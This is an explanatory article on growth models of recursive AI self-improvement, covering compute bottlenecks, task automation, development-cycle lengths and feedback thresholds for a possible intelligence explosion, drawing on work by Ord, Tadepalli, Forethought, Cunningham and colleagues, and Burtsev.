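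If σ is above one, labour can substitute for compute, and progress accelerates when λ is larger than β, as in the model without compute. If σ is exactly one, λ times labour's share of research input must exceed β. If σ is below one, compute caps research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

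Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to changes in wages and the price of compute. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If wages double relative to the price of compute, the formula implies that compute per researcher rises by a factor of $2^\sigma$. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

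Their baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour appeared to replace each other easily. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but zero is within one standard error of the estimate. If σ is zero, additional researchers contribute nothing unless the number of large experiments rises with them.

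The same history can support both results. For example, suppose a company's wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, and the company uses eight times as much compute per researcher. Its largest training run also becomes eight times as big.

| Input | Price relative to wages | Amount per researcher | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | half as high | 8 times as much | 3 |
| Experiments at the largest scale | 4 times as high | unchanged | 0 |

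The price of compute halved, but each large experiment needed eight times as much of it and so cost four times as much. The company still ran just as many large experiments per researcher, as it would if researchers couldn't do without them. Its much larger purchases of compute therefore need not mean that it was substituting compute for researchers.

Which estimate to believe depends on whether useful experiments have to get larger as the best models do. Whitfill and Wu note that the baseline uses better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

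That test is weaker than it looks because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. The size of training runs therefore almost determines the variable it is supposed to help explain. The assumption also means that the number of large experiments per company never changes, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. The two sources may be using different definitions. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

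Other parts of the data are also rough. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report similar results from their alternative calculations, but the baseline estimate is less stable than this suggests. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is too imprecise to rule out values below one. With compute prices calculated differently, σ drops below one, to 0.89. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

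They suggest that AI companies could do better by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Since this would be expensive, companies could instead ask managers how much faster their teams would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

People who expect a software intelligence explosion reply that a large AI workforce would need less compute for each discovery. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, that small tests can substitute for large ones, and that AI researchers could choose their experiments more carefully.

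Reducing the compute needed for experiments helps less if experiments must match the scale of the best models. Whitfill and Wu measure the number of large experiments by dividing research compute by the compute of the largest training run. A better algorithm makes both more effective by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. A company could instead use the efficiency gains to shrink its largest model and run more experiments at full scale, but it would give up the more capable model it could have trained.

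Small tests are a more promising way around the limit. If a company can learn what it needs from training runs a thousand times smaller than its largest, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-size run. This raises the ceiling on research effort a thousandfold, but only once. To keep progress accelerating with σ below one, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from still smaller runs, but at some point a small model no longer behaves like a large one.

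The gain from choosing experiments well is also limited. If one experiment in twenty now leads to an improvement, a researcher who always picked the right one would make twenty times as many discoveries with the same compute. Further gains would have to come from ideas that each improve the model more. A twentyfold gain would still matter a great deal to a company, and people have never had enough research labour to find out how far careful experimental design can go. This is also a weakness of Whitfill and Wu's estimates, which come from companies staffed by humans. An automated lab might have thousands of times as much labour per chip.

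### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Training compute can also limit progress by determining how much a better algorithm helps. Algorithmic efficiency is usually measured as if an improvement reduced the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model should also halve it for a large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with older and newer methods. Most improvements to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, saved less than half of the compute, and together they saved about the same proportion at every size tested. But the saving from switching to transformers from LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one piece at a time, grew with the level of performance. An LSTM needed 7.9 times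 as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023, and combined it with other estimates to reconstruct the progress made since 2012:

| Source of progress | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times |
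| Improvements that work equally at all scales | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The gains that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms, which are appropriate because the gains multiply. At about a millionth of the compute used in 2023, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold.

An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had found the opposite. It allowed for algorithms that change how steeply performance improves with size and data, but found their contribution negligible. But it relied on published models, and newer ones tended to be both larger and better designed, which makes the effects of size and design hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly, but their largest model had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond that size. When they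 raised or lowered the estimated difference in slopes between LSTMs and transformers by 25 percent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their study stops at 2023 and does not cover reinforcement learning or models that reason at length before answering.

If the finding holds, part of what looks like progress in algorithms is growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, so nothing new is invented from one model to the next. Their efficiency compared with LSTMs still rises by about 63 percent a year, because the design's advantage over LSTMs grows with model size, while their efficiency compared with ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

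With a fixed stock of chips, this automatic growth would stop. New designs could still bring large gains, since transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 scale. But historical estimates of r include the automatic growth, and Davidson and Houlden's correction for it, a 44 percent cut to r, may be too small. However, companies expected to have more compute every year, so they had reason to look for methods that work best at scale. With a fixed stock, they might look for other methods and find more of them.

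The same result weakens the case for small experiments. A method that is excellent at full scale may show little benefit in a small test, or even do worse than the existing method. AI researchers who relied on small tests would reject it.

### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli combines the task model with the Jones model and lets AI progress determine how many tasks AI can do. In his model, *capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform, and *efficiency* is how much work a chip does on those tasks. Improvement at a task AI could already do counts as a gain in efficiency.

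The share of tasks left to people is $A^{-\mu}$, where A is the level of AI technology. The amount of AI labour on a fixed stock of chips is proportional to $A^{\eta}$. An advance in technology improves capability more when μ is larger, and efficiency more when η is larger. AI never takes over every task, since $A^{-\mu}$ never reaches zero.

Research capacity then has two limits. It cannot exceed the total supply of labour, human and AI, which eventually grows in proportion to $A^\eta$. Nor can it exceed the ceiling from human-only tasks, $L(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$, which grows in proportion to $A^{\mu/(1-\sigma)}$. In the long run, capacity grows at the slower of these two rates. For progress to keep accelerating, each must be fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research:

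$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1.$$

When cumulative research doubles, AI labour doubles $r_E$ times (the efficiency returns) and the ceiling doubles $r_C$ times (the capability returns).

Greater efficiency cannot make up for a lack of capability, or vice versa. If efficiency improves but capability stalls, people become the bottleneck. At 90 percent automation and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, raising AI labour from 1,000 to 10,000 times the human staff increases capacity only from 207 to 315 times that of the human staff alone. If capability improves but efficiency stalls, the company has to spread the same AI labour over more tasks. With AI labour at ten times the human staff, raising automation from 90 to 99 percent leaves capacity at 11. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among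 AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, the research population is fixed and growth slows, as in the Jones model.

When both conditions hold, the model reaches infinity at a finite date even though people always have something left to do. As AI takes over more tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and the ceiling rises fast enough that it doesn't prevent the explosion. Aghion and colleagues considered a fixed share of automated tasks, so with σ below one, an explosion required every task to be automated. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion depends on the pace of automation, which can be estimated before automation is complete.

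### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from METR's time horizon. He assumes that a model can do every task up to the length of its time horizon and no longer ones. Given how research work is distributed across task lengths, he can then calculate how much the share of work that AI can do grows as the horizon lengthens.

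He estimated the distribution from 96 tasks in METR's tests that people had completed under timed conditions. For $T$ above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than $T$ appears to fall roughly as $T^{-1.31}$. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60 percent ($1 - 2^{-1.31}$) of the work still left to people.

This is the least secure step in the calibration. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, the exponent is 0.52 and each doubling automates about 30 percent of what remains. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike the task of deciding on a research direction.

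The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to increases in compute, which would not occur in a software intelligence explosion. After allowing for σ and dividing by the growth of research staff, he gets capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research would raise the ceiling about 11-fold. This is far more than the doubling needed.

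Efficiency returns are only 1.07, so on these figures efficiency determines how fast progress goes. That figure pools four rates of efficiency growth that differ widely. The one based on the price of running models has half the weight and would give returns of 1.36 on its own. Another, from Gundlach and colleagues, counts only improvements that work equally at all scales. It would give returns of about 0.1 on its own, and leaving it out would raise the average to about 1.26.

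### What the simulation counts

Tadepalli then drew values for all six inputs at random from ranges based on published estimates, and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 95 percent interval for capability returns, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values below one, as does the interval for efficiency returns. The median for capability returns is 2.01, well under the baseline of 3.45, mainly because the ranges for σ and the task-length exponent extend much further below their baseline values than above them. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent of draws, a result Tadepalli considers more robust than the 49 percent.

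Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear if particular inputs were known exactly. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. The remainder depends on combinations of inputs. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress meet both conditions, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Within this model, better measurements of how quickly AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. For the same reason, Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to prevent a software intelligence explosion should target efficiency. At the baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent one.

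The 49 percent is the share of draws that meet the two conditions, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose for the inputs. He stresses that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It also includes cases in which progress accelerates so slowly that few people would call it an explosion. If the lower of the two returns is 1.07, for example, a tenfold increase in cumulative research, after allowing for duplicated work, eventually raises the growth rate by only about 17 percent.

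The model also leaves out several things that could change the result in either direction. An AI whose judgement about what to research is better than any human's counts only as more efficient at that task, although such judgement could matter much more. Because some work in the model always remains for people, it cannot describe a lab in which AI does everything.

The model includes only the chips that run AI researchers and omits compute for experiments and training, which probably makes acceleration look easier than it is. Tadepalli mentions an alternative measure of research input in which compute for experiments accounts for two thirds of research spending and grows faster than staff. By that measure, research input grows by 1.15 a year on a logarithmic scale instead of 0.86. Efficiency grows by 0.92, so returns are 0.92/1.15, or 0.80. If the chips for experiments were fixed and σ between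 labour and compute were one, AI would increase only the third of research input that comes from labour, and returns would fall to about 0.27. Even if efficiency gains reduced the compute needed for experiments in the same proportion, returns would be no higher than 0.80.

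## How the time needed for each cycle limits growth

Even with plenty of AI labour and chips, a company that finds a better training method must train a model with it, test the model and put it to work before that model can help with the next improvement. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every gain in A immediately speeds up further gains, so the equation leaves out this delay.

Ord uses the example of a microphone near a loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a sound, the loudspeaker plays it more loudly, and the louder sound travels back to the microphone. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second. People hardly notice such short steps, so a continuous curve is a good approximation, but in AI research a step can last months or years.

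The approximation does little harm to some kinds of growth and a great deal to others. Take a process that starts at 1 and initially grows by 100 percent a year. Suppose that gains start contributing to further growth only at fixed intervals, as when a bank adds interest to a savings account. After one year, the level is:

| Gains start contributing | dA/dt = A | dA/dt = A² |
|---|---|---|
| After a year | 2 | 2 |
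| Every quarter | 2.44 | 3.65 |
| Every month | 2.61 | 6.86 |
| Immediately | 2.72 | infinite |

For exponential growth, the continuous equation gives a result about a third higher than yearly compounding. With A² feedback, monthly compounding gives 6.86, while the continuous equation gives infinity. The whole difference comes from gains that compound in less than a month.

### Ord's theorem

Ord therefore models progress as a sequence of improvements. Cycle n raises A by $\Delta A_n$ and takes a time $T_n$. He calls this the generation time, by analogy with epidemics, where the term means the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. His theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

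$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

In words, the generation times must add up to a finite total, and the improvements must add up without limit.

To prove this, first suppose that the improvements add up without limit and the generation times have a finite total. A then passes any given level after some finite number of cycles. Those cycles end before the total time is up, because later cycles take some of it, so A passes every level before a fixed date. Now suppose that the generation times add up to infinity. Only finitely many cycles can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If instead the improvements have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total.

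If every cycle takes the same time, the generation times add up to infinity and growth cannot be singular, no matter how large the improvements are. Suppose that each cycle takes three months and raises A by A². The continuous equation with the same starting speed reaches infinity after three months. In cycles, growth looks like this:

| Months | A | Doubling time over the latest cycle |
|---|---|---|
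| 0 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 91 days |
| 6 | 6 | 58 days |
| 9 | 42 | 33 days |
| 12 | 1,806 | 17 days |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 8 days |
| 18 | 10.7 trillion | 4 days |

The doubling time falls towards zero, as it does before a singularity, but A always stays finite. For this reason, Ord warns against relying on doubling times, which can fall because cycles get shorter or because each cycle achieves more. Only shorter cycles can produce a singularity.

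Singular growth can be slow for a long time, and growth without a singularity can be more alarming to live through. In one of Ord's examples, cycle n takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds 1/n to A. If the unit is a year, the cycle times add up to about 101 years, so A reaches infinity by then, but it takes almost ten years to rise by 10. In another example, cycle n takes 1/n units and multiplies A by $2^A$. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity in finite time. But starting from 1, it goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits in just over two years.

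A company can start a new cycle before finishing the last one, developing new methods while a model is training, so that improvements arrive almost continuously. The theorem still applies if every improvement takes some minimum time to affect further research. Ord models this case with the delay equation dA/dt = f(A(t − T)). During the first period of length T, the speed of progress depends only on values A had before the period began, so A is still finite when the period ends. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

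Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a model of automated research with diminishing returns. Any fixed delay in deploying improvements prevents A from reaching infinity. Growth is still extremely fast if the returns to research, r, are above one, because the total number of doublings is eventually multiplied by r after each delay. With r = 1.2 and a delay of three months, that total roughly doubles every year, so a lab that had achieved 20 doublings would have about 40 a year later. The length of the development cycle also caps how fast improvements can amplify in the stability model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026).

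### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Singular growth remains possible if better AI also shortens the cycle. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when humans do all the research. Once artificial computer scientists match human ones in number and ability, research goes twice as fast and the halving time falls to two years. Cheaper computing then makes it possible to afford more artificial scientists, who reduce the cost of computing further.

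Ord turns this idea into a simple series. AI does all the research, and every doubling of computing speed makes the AI researchers work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the total is

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

Both conditions of the theorem hold, so the series ends in a singularity. In a continuous version, where every small gain in speed takes effect immediately, the singularity comes after 2.9 years. Having to finish each doubling before its gains take effect delays the singularity in this case but doesn't prevent it.

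Solomonoff's own equations also include the cost of the machines. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, relative to the human one, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, relative to the starting level. With spending at a rate R,

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = \frac{\ln 2}{4}\,c.$$

R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the entire human community has. With R = 1, c reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth 21.5. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he instead expected growth of at least 100-fold over the 11 years.

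In the four-year series, the doublings would eventually become too short for building new chips. After ten doublings, 34 hours would remain, and researchers and factories would have to design, make and install the next generation of chips in 17 of them. If each generation of chips takes at least a year, the doublings take two years, then one year each, and growth becomes exponential. Physical limits on chips would eventually end exponential growth too. Ord adds that Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips, has needed ever more researchers and capital, so the doublings would not shorten as quickly as the series assumes.

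In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how quickly computing speed must grow with knowledge to produce a singularity. He first assumed that speed grows exponentially with knowledge, then decided that this was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a larger stock of it takes more computation to search. He found that much weaker assumptions still led to a singularity, such as speed growing with the square of knowledge. If speed grew only in proportion to knowledge, the result was exponential growth.

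Suppose the first cycle takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n times as fast as the first. A hundred generations then take about ten years, and every further tenfold increase in their number takes another 4.6 years. If the nth generation works n² times as fast, infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, narrowed down the threshold between these two cases in continuous equations, and Ord shows that the same threshold applies to cycles. A speed-up of n(log n)² is enough to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, but n log n is slightly too slow. The speed-up required of any one generation is modest, but every later generation has to meet the requirement too, and the factories that make the machines have to keep up.

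### Cycle lengths in AI development

The feedback loops that Ord lists take from seconds to decades. An AI agent can redesign its scaffolding, the program that lets a language model use tools and carry out tasks, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. Producing a better chip with existing processes takes years. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on current chips, would take decades.

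The shortest cycles also change the smallest part of the AI system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffolding still runs on the same language model, and Ord expects its gains to run out quickly. Testing the changes also takes time. Each round of the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench took roughly four hours.

*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that in early 2025 a full training run for a leading model took about three months, while one to two years passed between releases of frontier models. Most of the cycle was therefore spent on something other than training. If a generation takes 15 months, including three months of training, infinitely fast research would still leave a three-month cycle, a fifth as long as before.

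However, release dates are an imprecise guide to generation time. A company can release several versions of one pretrained model, which makes generations look shorter than they are. It can also use a new model for its own research months before releasing it, so a cycle may finish before outsiders can see it.

### Retraining from scratch

Forethought argues that the months needed to train a model in each cycle would slow a software intelligence explosion but not block it, because better algorithms can shorten both training and the cycle. When an advance halves the compute needed for a given level of capability, a company can use the same chips to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time.

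Forethought estimates that without retraining, software would have to double about five times for progress to become twice as fast. The growth rate rises as $A^{p-1}$, so this corresponds to a feedback exponent p of 1.2. With retraining, it would take six doublings, five to make research twice as fast and one to halve the training time, and p would fall to about 1.17. Retraining has a larger effect in more extreme scenarios. If one doubling would be enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, and p would fall from 2 to 1.5.

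A singularity remains possible here because training times can shrink towards zero, but they shrink slowly. If the length of a 100-day training run halves with every six doublings in software, it takes 36 doublings, a nearly 70-billion-fold improvement, to bring it down to a day and a half. Software might reach its limits before then. The calculation assumes that a company can keep spreading training across all its chips as runs get shorter. Forethought acknowledges that if it can't, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

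Forethought also simulated the period after AI takes over all AI research, with software initially doubling about once a month. One version lets the company apply every improvement immediately. The other makes it divide its chips equally between research and continuous retraining. The table shows how many months software takes to reach infinity:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | Initial run of 30 days | Initial run of 100 days |
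|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion last two to three and a half times as long. The slowdown is larger than in the first analysis because the simulation starts with software improving ten times as fast as in early 2025 but training runs still lasting 30 or 100 days. If automation came gradually, companies would probably have shortened their training runs along the way. Some of the slowdown may also come from giving only half the chips to research.

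Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs get shorter before it starts, or improvements that need no retraining turn out to be large. These improvements include better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running an existing model.

Even with retraining, every simulated explosion reaches infinity, because the simulation treats training as continuous, so a better algorithm starts to improve the AI as soon as researchers find it. If a new model needed even one day of training and testing before it could do research, Ord's theorem would rule out infinity in every row of the table.

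### Growth with a shortest possible cycle

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they have a minimum and each cycle improves A by the same proportion, an explosion would start with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI took over more of the work, cycles would get shorter and growth would become super-exponential. Once cycles were as short as they could be, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as A approached a ceiling.

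Suppose each cycle doubles algorithmic efficiency. The first cycle takes 12 months, and each later one takes 25 percent less time than the one before until the cycle time reaches the floor. Without a floor, infinitely many cycles would take four years in total.

| Shortest cycle | Improvement after four years | Eventual growth per year | Time to a millionfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 16-fold | 2-fold | 20 years |
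| 6 months | 64-fold | 4-fold | 10.8 years |
| 3 months | 256-fold | 16-fold | 6.8 years |
| 1 month | 4,096-fold | 4,096-fold | 4.6 years |
| No floor | infinite | – | just under 4 years |

A minimum cycle time of one month prevents improvement from becoming infinite in a finite time but delays the millionfold improvement by less than eight months, while a minimum of six months delays it by almost seven years. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends much more on how long the minimum cycle time is than on whether there is a minimum at all.

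The floor would also be hard to predict from earlier cycles. In the one-month case, each cycle is exactly 25 percent shorter than the last for the first 44 months. A forecaster who extrapolated this trend would predict infinite efficiency in month 48, but the actual improvement by then is about 4,000-fold.

The example assumes that a one-month cycle achieves as much as a 12-month cycle did. AI researchers would therefore have to do a year's work in a month, or more if ideas were getting harder to find. If they fell short, growth would slow even though the cycles stayed short. But the assumption could also be too pessimistic. If the AI workforce kept growing after the cycles had reached their minimum length, each cycle might bring larger gains than the last, and growth would stay super-exponential, as in the A² example. Ord allows for other patterns of improvement, though he finds it quite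 plausible that each cycle improves AI by a constant proportion.

In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that RSI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't think that makes it safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring what would otherwise be a decade of progress.

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The reports could show how quickly cycles were getting shorter and whether they had stopped getting shorter, but not whether growth was heading for a singularity, since that depends on all future cycles.

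Regulators would have to specify when a cycle starts and ends. For the 15-month generation described above, a company could report three months if it counted only training, or 15 if it counted everything from the first experiments until it began using the new model for research. Regulators would also need to know how much each cycle improved the models, because growth can accelerate even when cycles stay the same length.

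## Several feedback loops at once

A better training method can help a company's later research in several ways. It makes the company's AI researchers more capable. It also makes the company's product more valuable, which brings in money for chips. Rivals who copy the method may publish improvements to it. Together, these effects can accelerate progress even if each is too weak to sustain acceleration alone.

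### Multiplying and adding elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a graph, with an arrow from every input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total feedback is the sum over all loops. If the total is above one, the growth rate rises as the technology advances.

In their baseline model, algorithmic efficiency A affects its own speed of improvement, written $\dot{A}$, in two ways. It has a direct effect, because the ideas already found make the next ones easier or harder to find. It also raises the capability C of the AI systems that do the research, which is what they call the core loop. The condition for acceleration is

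$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ is the elasticity of Y with respect to X.

Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency makes AI systems 0.8 percent more capable, and a 1 percent rise in capability speeds up research by 0.75 percent. The core loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the direct effect is 0.5, the total is 1.1, and each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7 percent. If either link in the core loop were half as strong, the total would be 0.8, and each doubling would lower the growth rate by 13 percent.

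The rule also avoids part of the problem of choosing a scale for capability. Replacing C with its square would double the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency and halve the elasticity of research speed with respect to capability, so their product would stay the same. The scale still matters for whether capability itself accelerates, because that depends on how capability responds to efficiency.

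That response may differ between kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities are part of the core loop. Suppose the total feedback is 1.1, but each doubling of efficiency makes broad capabilities 10 percent less responsive to further efficiency gains. Efficiency then grows about 7 percent faster after each doubling, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 3.5 percent. They find a split like this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, while a shortage of data could slow progress in other practical areas.

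### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev treats the same problem as one of stability. If a laboratory makes a small gain in research capability beyond the progress it was already making, that gain may lead to further gains that grow from one development cycle to the next, or its effects may die away. Burtsev defines a number R for AI research, similar to the reproduction number that determines whether cases multiply in an epidemic.

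The model measures capability by how much it costs to complete a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. Capability x rises by 0.01 when the average cost falls by about 1 percent. Three quantities then determine R:

- The feedback gain a is the percentage by which research productivity would rise for each 1 percent improvement in capability, if nothing got in the way.
- The share s is the part of this gain that survives the development pipeline and ends up in a working successor.
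- The hardening h is the percentage by which productivity falls for each 1 percent improvement, because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

The reproduction number is

$$R = \frac{sa}{h}.$$

With a = 3, s = 0.5 and h = 2, a 1 percent improvement raises productivity by 1.5 percent through feedback and lowers it by 2 percent through hardening. R is 0.75, so the effect of a small gain dies away. If the company improved its pipeline enough to raise s to 0.8, R would rise to 1.2 without any increase in its AI's capability.

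The share s depends on the whole organisation and is different from autonomy. A company can have a high share while people review every change, if they work quickly and put the good changes into the next model. A fully autonomous system can have a low share if most of its proposals fail their tests or never reach the successor. The share could also fall as output grows. If reviewers can handle 20 proposals a week, a system that writes 100 will contribute no more than one that writes 20 of the same quality, unless review becomes faster.

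### Three forms of the same threshold

In the simplest case, Burtsev's R equals the returns to research, λ/β, and the condition R > 1 agrees with the elasticity rule. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, every gain takes effect at once and nothing is lost in the pipeline. The Jones model with AI labour, which Ord writes with the exponent 1 + λ − β, then applies. If costs on every task fall in proportion to 1/A, capability x is log A, and dividing the growth equation by A gives

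$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,e^{\lambda x}\,e^{-\beta x}$$

where k is a constant. The factor $e^{\lambda x}$ is the extra research done by better AI, so the feedback gain is λ. The factor $e^{-\beta x}$ is the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the hardening is β. Hence R = λ/β.

In the elasticity rule, the direct effect is 1 − β and the core loop has strength λ. The feedback exponent p is their sum, 1 + λ − β, which is above one exactly when λ/β is above one.

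The three tests share a threshold, but their values are not interchangeable. For example, halving both λ and β leaves R unchanged but moves p halfway towards one, so growth accelerates more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues also write their condition as a ratio, by moving the direct effect to the other side and dividing:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} > 1.$$

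The numerator is the strength of the core loop and the denominator is the hardening, so this ratio is the same as R. Burtsev notes the close relationship and says the two papers reached the condition independently. Their agreement does not add evidence that real AI research has crossed the threshold, since both results follow from the same balance between feedback and difficulty.

### Pace, delay and hardening

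Burtsev's model goes further than a threshold because it includes the delay T before a gain helps with later research. Let ξ be the extra capability from a small gain and v the current speed of progress. Then

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = v\left[sa\,\xi(t-T) - h\,\xi(t)\right].$$

The speed v multiplies both the feedback and the hardening. More staff or more chips can therefore make progress faster without changing whether small gains amplify. A company with R = 0.5 could double its efficiency every month for a while if it kept adding enough staff and chips.

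A company can also cross the threshold without any visible change. Suppose a company's efficiency doubles once a year, with a hardening of 0.5 and a delay of six months. If R has just risen to 1.05, the effect of a small gain would take about 47 years to double at that pace. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification, and that an observer has to measure feedback and hardening over successive cycles instead of relying on the slope of a benchmark curve. In practice, extra compute might also raise R, for example by removing a bottleneck in testing, so pace and feedback are harder to separate in a real company than in the equation.

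The delay limits how quickly small gains can amplify. One trip round the loop takes a time T and multiplies a gain by at most R, so the rate of amplification cannot exceed

$$\frac{\ln R}{T}.$$

With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the limit is 0.81 a year, and a small gain needs at least 10.3 months to double. With a hardening of 0.5, the time needed at different speeds of research is:

| Doublings of efficiency per year | Time for a small gain to double |
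|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years |
| 10 | 16 months |
| 100 | 10.8 months |
| Unlimited | 10.3 months |

Going from one doubling a year to ten cuts the time by more than two thirds. A further tenfold increase in speed saves only five months, so the company would do better to shorten the cycle. The limit applies to the effect of an extra gain, not to how fast the AI's overall capability can rise.

An amplifying phase can end if research gets harder more quickly than the feedback gets stronger. Burtsev illustrates this with a research paradigm that has a fixed limit X. Hardening is 2/(X − x), so with X = 1 it is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 10 at x = 0.8. Meanwhile, the share of gains that survives the pipeline rises from half towards one as AI improves. Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a specified set of tasks, at x = 0.5, and superintelligence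 at x = 0.8. The simulations gave these times:

| Feedback gain a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

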